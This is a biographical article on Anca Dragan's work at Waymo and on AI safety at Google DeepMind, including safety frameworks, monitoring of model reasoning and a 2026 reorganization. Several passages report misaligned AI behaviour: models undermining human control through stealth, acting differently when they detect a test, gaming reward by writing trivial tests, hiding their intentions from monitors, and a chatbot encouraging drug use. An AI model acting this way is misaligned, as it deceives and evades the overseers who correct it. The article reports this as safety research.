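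Sources describe Dragan's post at Waymo differently. The August 2019 interview calls her a "Waymo research scientist". The undated biography *Anca Dragan* calls her a staff research scientist who advised the Behavior team, which was responsible for prediction and planning. An online career profile, also titled *Anca Dragan*, lists her as "Staff Research Scientist (Consultant)", starting in January 2018. These titles are compatible, since a company can give a part-time consultant a staff scientist's title. Press coverage in early 2024 called her a former Waymo scientist, so if the profile's date is right, she worked with the company for up to six years.

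Dragan told Waymo that one of the projects that most excited her was making the simulated road users in its tests more realistic. The company tests new software by replaying miles its cars have already driven. If the new software brakes earlier than the old one did, the other drivers in the recording should react, so the moving-obstacle problem also arises in testing. She said she had once thought generating behavior was the hard part, and that Waymo showed her how difficult testing and simulation are.

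In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes its driver as an advanced AI system. Dragan advised Waymo on parts of driving that increasingly rely on machine learning, but none of the accounts of her role credits her with a particular model or safety result.

### Waymo's safety record

When Google DeepMind appointed Dragan to lead AI safety in 2024, press coverage suggested that her consulting for Waymo might draw criticism because of the company's recent driving record. Holding that record against her would require evidence that it was poor and that her advice had contributed to it. She was a part-time adviser to one team, and the accounts of her work don't connect her to any particular crash. For the same reason, Waymo's successes are weak evidence of her skill in safety.

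Waymo's overall safety record was also better than the criticism implied. In a study by Waymo staff, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million driverless miles through October 2023, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. The low average does not excuse individual failures, but it makes them a poor basis for judging the whole program, and an even poorer one for judging a single adviser.

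Independent researchers have since reached a similar conclusion. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization, published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The IIHS examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

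Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Companies must report minor incidents that most people would never report to the police, so IIHS researchers read the crash reports and decided which ones a reasonable person would have reported. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars. They could not calculate rates for other companies, which do not publish their mileage. They consider the current reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

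Waymo's own figures are more recent and cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The company adjusts the human rates for the areas where its cars drive and, for injury crashes, also for unreported crashes. Its injury-crash estimate is close to the IIHS figure, though the methods differ.

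These rates don't measure the excessive caution that Dragan's research addressed, since a car can avoid crashes and still hold up traffic. Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes also varies by type, with 96 percent fewer crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48 percent fewer rear-end crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the rear-end figure includes those in which a human driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

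## Leading AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind

Dragan had worked for Waymo as an adviser, but in 2024 she took charge of safety work on Gemini, Google's family of large AI models. On February 21 of that year, Google DeepMind announced AI Safety and Alignment, an organization headed by Dragan. It combined existing safety teams with a new one, Wiggers (2024) reported in TechCrunch in *Google DeepMind announces AI Safety and Alignment*. The new team, based in the United States, would work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical systems that can do any task a human can. It worked alongside Scalable Alignment, a London team that was already studying how to control future superintelligent systems.

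Other teams in the organization built safeguards into the Gemini models then in use. Their first tasks included preventing bad medical advice, protecting children and keeping the models from amplifying bias. With the right prompt, those models would write deceptive material about the upcoming US presidential election, and they supported false claims about the Titan submersible with invented citations.

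Dragan told Wiggers that she wanted models to understand human preferences better, "to know what they don't know", and to allow for differences and changes in people's values. At Berkeley she had pursued similar aims with robots that were unsure what people wanted. She also listed practical measures, such as correcting for human biases in training data, monitoring models in use and asking users to confirm consequential decisions. But she said these left open the problem that a model might misbehave in a small fraction of cases that testers would struggle to find.

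Rare dangerous behavior is hard to catch in testing. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a test of 100,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. A billion conversations with the public would still include about 1,000 dangerous ones.

### Her post and her organization

Dragan planned to divide her time between DeepMind and her Berkeley lab. Wiggers suggested that a job this serious might need a director's full attention, but Dragan replied that the two lines of research complemented each other. She may have since gone on leave from Berkeley to focus on DeepMind, as an online career profile, *Anca Dragan*, says, though a third-party profile is weak evidence. A profile by the research organization FAR.AI, also titled *Anca Dragan*, lists her as Director, AI Safety and Alignment, and as an associate professor at Berkeley, a post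 she could keep while on leave.

Both profiles are undated, and so is the website of the DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that researchers at Google and Google DeepMind started. The site lists an essay by Dragan and her colleague Rohin Shah, but the listing doesn't give her job title, so it is only indirect evidence that she still leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

In August 2024, Dragan, Shah and Seb Farquhar described the organization's structure. Gemini Safety handled safety training for current models, Voices of All in Alignment worked on techniques for people with different values, and the AGI Safety and Alignment Team studied risks from more capable systems. Dragan headed the whole organization and helped lead the AGI team, but the careers organization 80,000 Hours introduces Shah as head of AGI alignment and safety.

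### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

In February 2024, Dragan said DeepMind would "soon" commit to a framework for evaluating the risks of its models. The company published the Frontier Safety Framework that May. Dragan signed the announcement with Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, and Helen King, the company's senior director of responsibility.

Under the framework, DeepMind's researchers start with a severe harm, such as a major cyberattack, and identify the minimum capabilities a model would need to contribute to it. They call this minimum a critical capability level. In the second version of the framework, for example, a model reaches one of the levels for cyberattacks if it can cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more.

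Researchers then test whether models are approaching a level. They set an alert threshold below that level, because a model can improve between tests and safeguards take time to build. In the first version, DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

When a model crosses the alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan with two kinds of mitigation. Security mitigations make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Deployment mitigations, such as filters and monitoring, make it harder to misuse the model through Google's own products. Both are needed, since a thief who has the weights can run the model without the filters. Before general release of a model that has reached a critical level, developers also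 have to make a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body reviews the safety case.

Google used part of this process in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for the cyberattack level described above. Google concluded that the model had not reached the level itself, but the company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on mitigations.

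DeepMind has revised the framework several times. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) consider version 2, from February 2025, especially important. It set out more clearly which mitigations each level calls for, and they say it made Google DeepMind the first company to include a section on misalignment in such a framework. The section covers models that might use situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control. It proposes monitoring a model's written reasoning for as long as the model cannot evade that monitoring.

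Version 3, which Dragan helped announce in September 2025, added harmful manipulation as a risk. She and her Berkeley colleagues had found similar behavior, on a smaller scale, in chatbots trained on user ratings. Version 3 also extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels for less severe risks, with lighter governance obligations.

The framework depends on the quality of the tests, and the company that wants to release the model also sets the thresholds and judges the results. In Albergotti (2024), *Inside Google DeepMind’s effort to understand its own creations*, DeepMind's King said that automating the evaluation of models that handle images, video and sound was "almost premature". Models may also detect that they are being tested. Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it detected a test, because it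 treated the exercise as a test of strategic ability. A model that behaved better in tests than elsewhere would be more dangerous, because the tests would miss the problem.

### Four kinds of risk

In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues, including Dragan, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They sort the ways in which an advanced AI system could cause severe harm by who, if anyone, intends it. An AI system that helps run a power grid could illustrate all four:

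| Risk | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user makes the AI do harm, against the developer's wishes | A hacker uses it to cut off a city's power |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does something the developer did not intend | It hides a fault because reporting it would lower its score |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realizing it | It overloads a line that it doesn't know needs repair |
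| Structural risks | Many people and AI systems interact badly, with no single one at fault | Competing systems trade electricity in ways that together destabilize the supply |

The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment because ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and gradual deployment, already help with mistakes, and no single developer can fix a structural problem. Shah, Irpan and colleagues propose countering misuse by identifying dangerous capabilities and keeping them from people who would abuse them. This is the purpose of the Frontier Safety Framework.

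The paper proposes two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is to train the model to have the right goals. This becomes difficult once people can no longer tell whether the model's work is good, so the paper relies on amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. In a debate, for example, one model defends an answer, another looks for flaws in it, and a person decides which is right. For the second, developers assume that training has failed, so they treat the model as a possible insider threat, limit what it can access and monitor what it does.

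The boundary between misalignment and mistakes depends on what the AI knows, which is hard to establish. The chatbot in the Berkeley experiments encouraged gullible users to take drugs because those users rewarded it for doing so. Whether that was misalignment or a mistake depends on whether the model knew that its developers would object. Either way, the developers would have to change what they reward.

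### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that developers should monitor this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Dragan signed the paper along with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere.

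One objection is that a model's written reasoning may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. Shah and Farquhar accept that this often happens on easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything down. On a hard task, the model needs the text as working memory, much as a person needs paper for long division. Planning to deceive the model's overseers would probably also be hard enough to require written reasoning.

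Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile because developers could build models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, or penalize suspicious-looking reasoning during training, which might teach a model to hide its intentions rather than give them up. In her doctoral research, Dragan made a robot arm's motion more legible by optimizing it for legibility, but optimizing a chain of thought for how it looks to an overseer may make it less informative. The robot's designers knew its true goal and could score how well a motion revealed it, whereas a language model's overseers don't know its true goal and can reward only the appearance of a good one.

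The AGI Safety and Alignment Team did most of the monitoring research. Dragan co-signed the position paper, and she and Shah wrote the DeepMind Institute essay *The case for reasoning transparency*, which calls for preserving the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. She co-wrote the team's previous summary but did not sign the 2026 one.

One of the team's methods, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), addresses her question of what to optimize. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the reward that follows, so a model can learn early steps that make cheating possible later. Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and its reward is the share of tests the program passes. If its programs pass 60 percent of thorough tests and 100 percent of trivial ones, the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing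 the tests comes from an overseer, who rates how useful they are likely to be, and does not include the later pass rate. Trivial tests therefore score badly even if nobody understands how the model would have exploited them. However, the model can learn only long-term plans whose value the overseer can recognize in advance.

Shah and Farquhar also write that the team used to avoid working on current problems with Gemini, which it considered poor analogies for future risks. It now works closely with the Gemini teams, because it thinks today's models resemble the ones that will soon speed up AI research. This brings the team closer to the view Dragan gave Wiggers when she was appointed, that work on present-day harms and on catastrophic risks was "not mutually exclusive", because the technical remedies often overlap. She thought this attitude was partly why Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief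 executive, and co-founder Shane Legg had wanted to hire her.

### Her views on AI risk

Before she joined DeepMind, Dragan wrote a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. In it, she was "highly skeptical" that anyone could extrapolate current progress to general AI "anytime soon". But she worried that the AI methods of the time gave designers no way to avoid negative side effects, and that these could be catastrophic for society even if the systems were capable only in narrow areas.

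Her later publications present general AI as much closer. In April 2025 she, Shah, Legg and the security executive Four Flynn introduced the technical safety paper in a post on DeepMind's website, which opens with the claim that AGI could arrive within the coming years. The paper describes very capable systems as plausible by 2030, which is a weaker claim than calling them likely. Dragan may not agree with every estimate in a joint paper, but she is unlikely to have signed both the paper and the post if she had remained highly skeptical.

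Neither text explains why she changed her mind, if she did. Nor do her remarks to Wiggers in 2024, which emphasize continuity by connecting her new job to her PhD and her Berkeley research. The progress of language models is an obvious possible reason, but that is a guess.

Her concern with side effects stayed the same. In *What to optimize for*, her invited talk at ICML in July 2025, Dragan said she had long considered what to optimize "the deeper and harder question". The talk's abstract connects robot arms, virtual assistants, self-driving cars and Gemini through the problem of getting agents to do what people want without unintended side effects. Google DeepMind's *AI Safety...Ok Doomer* (2024), a podcast interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, also covers alignment, along with existential threats.

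Her approach to the problem has changed more than her description of it. In the Future of Life Institute statement, she called for rethinking how AI systems are designed. The 2025 paper assumes that developers will keep using roughly the current methods and looks for safeguards that work with them. This makes sense for someone responsible for an existing product, but it leaves less room for replacing the methods she had criticized.

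### Gemini's safety record

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report about three weeks later. Before the report appeared, Maxwell Zeff of TechCrunch reported that the company was releasing models faster than it published their safety reports. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told Zeff that the release was experimental and that Google had already tested the model for safety. Outside experts complained that the report was thin and did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. Google published a longer one later in April.

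In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI UK, accusing the company of breaking commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google DeepMind told *Time* that it was keeping those commitments, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined the model. The tests may well have been thorough, but the complaint was that the public could use the model before anyone outside could check the results, and calling a release experimental doesn't address that.

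Nobody can blame the late reports on one manager, though. Shah and Farquhar write that even work on the framework is now spread across a huge number of teams at Google. Product executives also influence what the company releases and when. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes expert reviews before each launch but does not show how much weight Dragan's organization has in them.

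### The 2026 reorganization

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu does not have the title of chief executive and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Some DeepMind employees saw the changes as a further loss of independence, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). The memos that Pichai and Hassabis (2026) published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* do not mention Dragan or her organization.

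Later that month, news broke that Google would move a separate AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that people inside the company were concerned the team would lose independence and find it harder to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that staff feared losing access.

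In April 2024, Pichai moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as he wrote in *Building for our AI future*. The 2026 move does the reverse, placing the team outside DeepMind. In principle, that could make the team freer to criticize DeepMind, but this is harder to believe when it belongs to the department responsible for lobbying.

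The consequences for Dragan's organization are unclear. According to an unsigned Daily News summary, *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, the responsibility team will keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources, and the teams working on model behavior, privacy and security will stay in DeepMind. Work on model behavior sounds like hers, but the summary doesn't name her organization.
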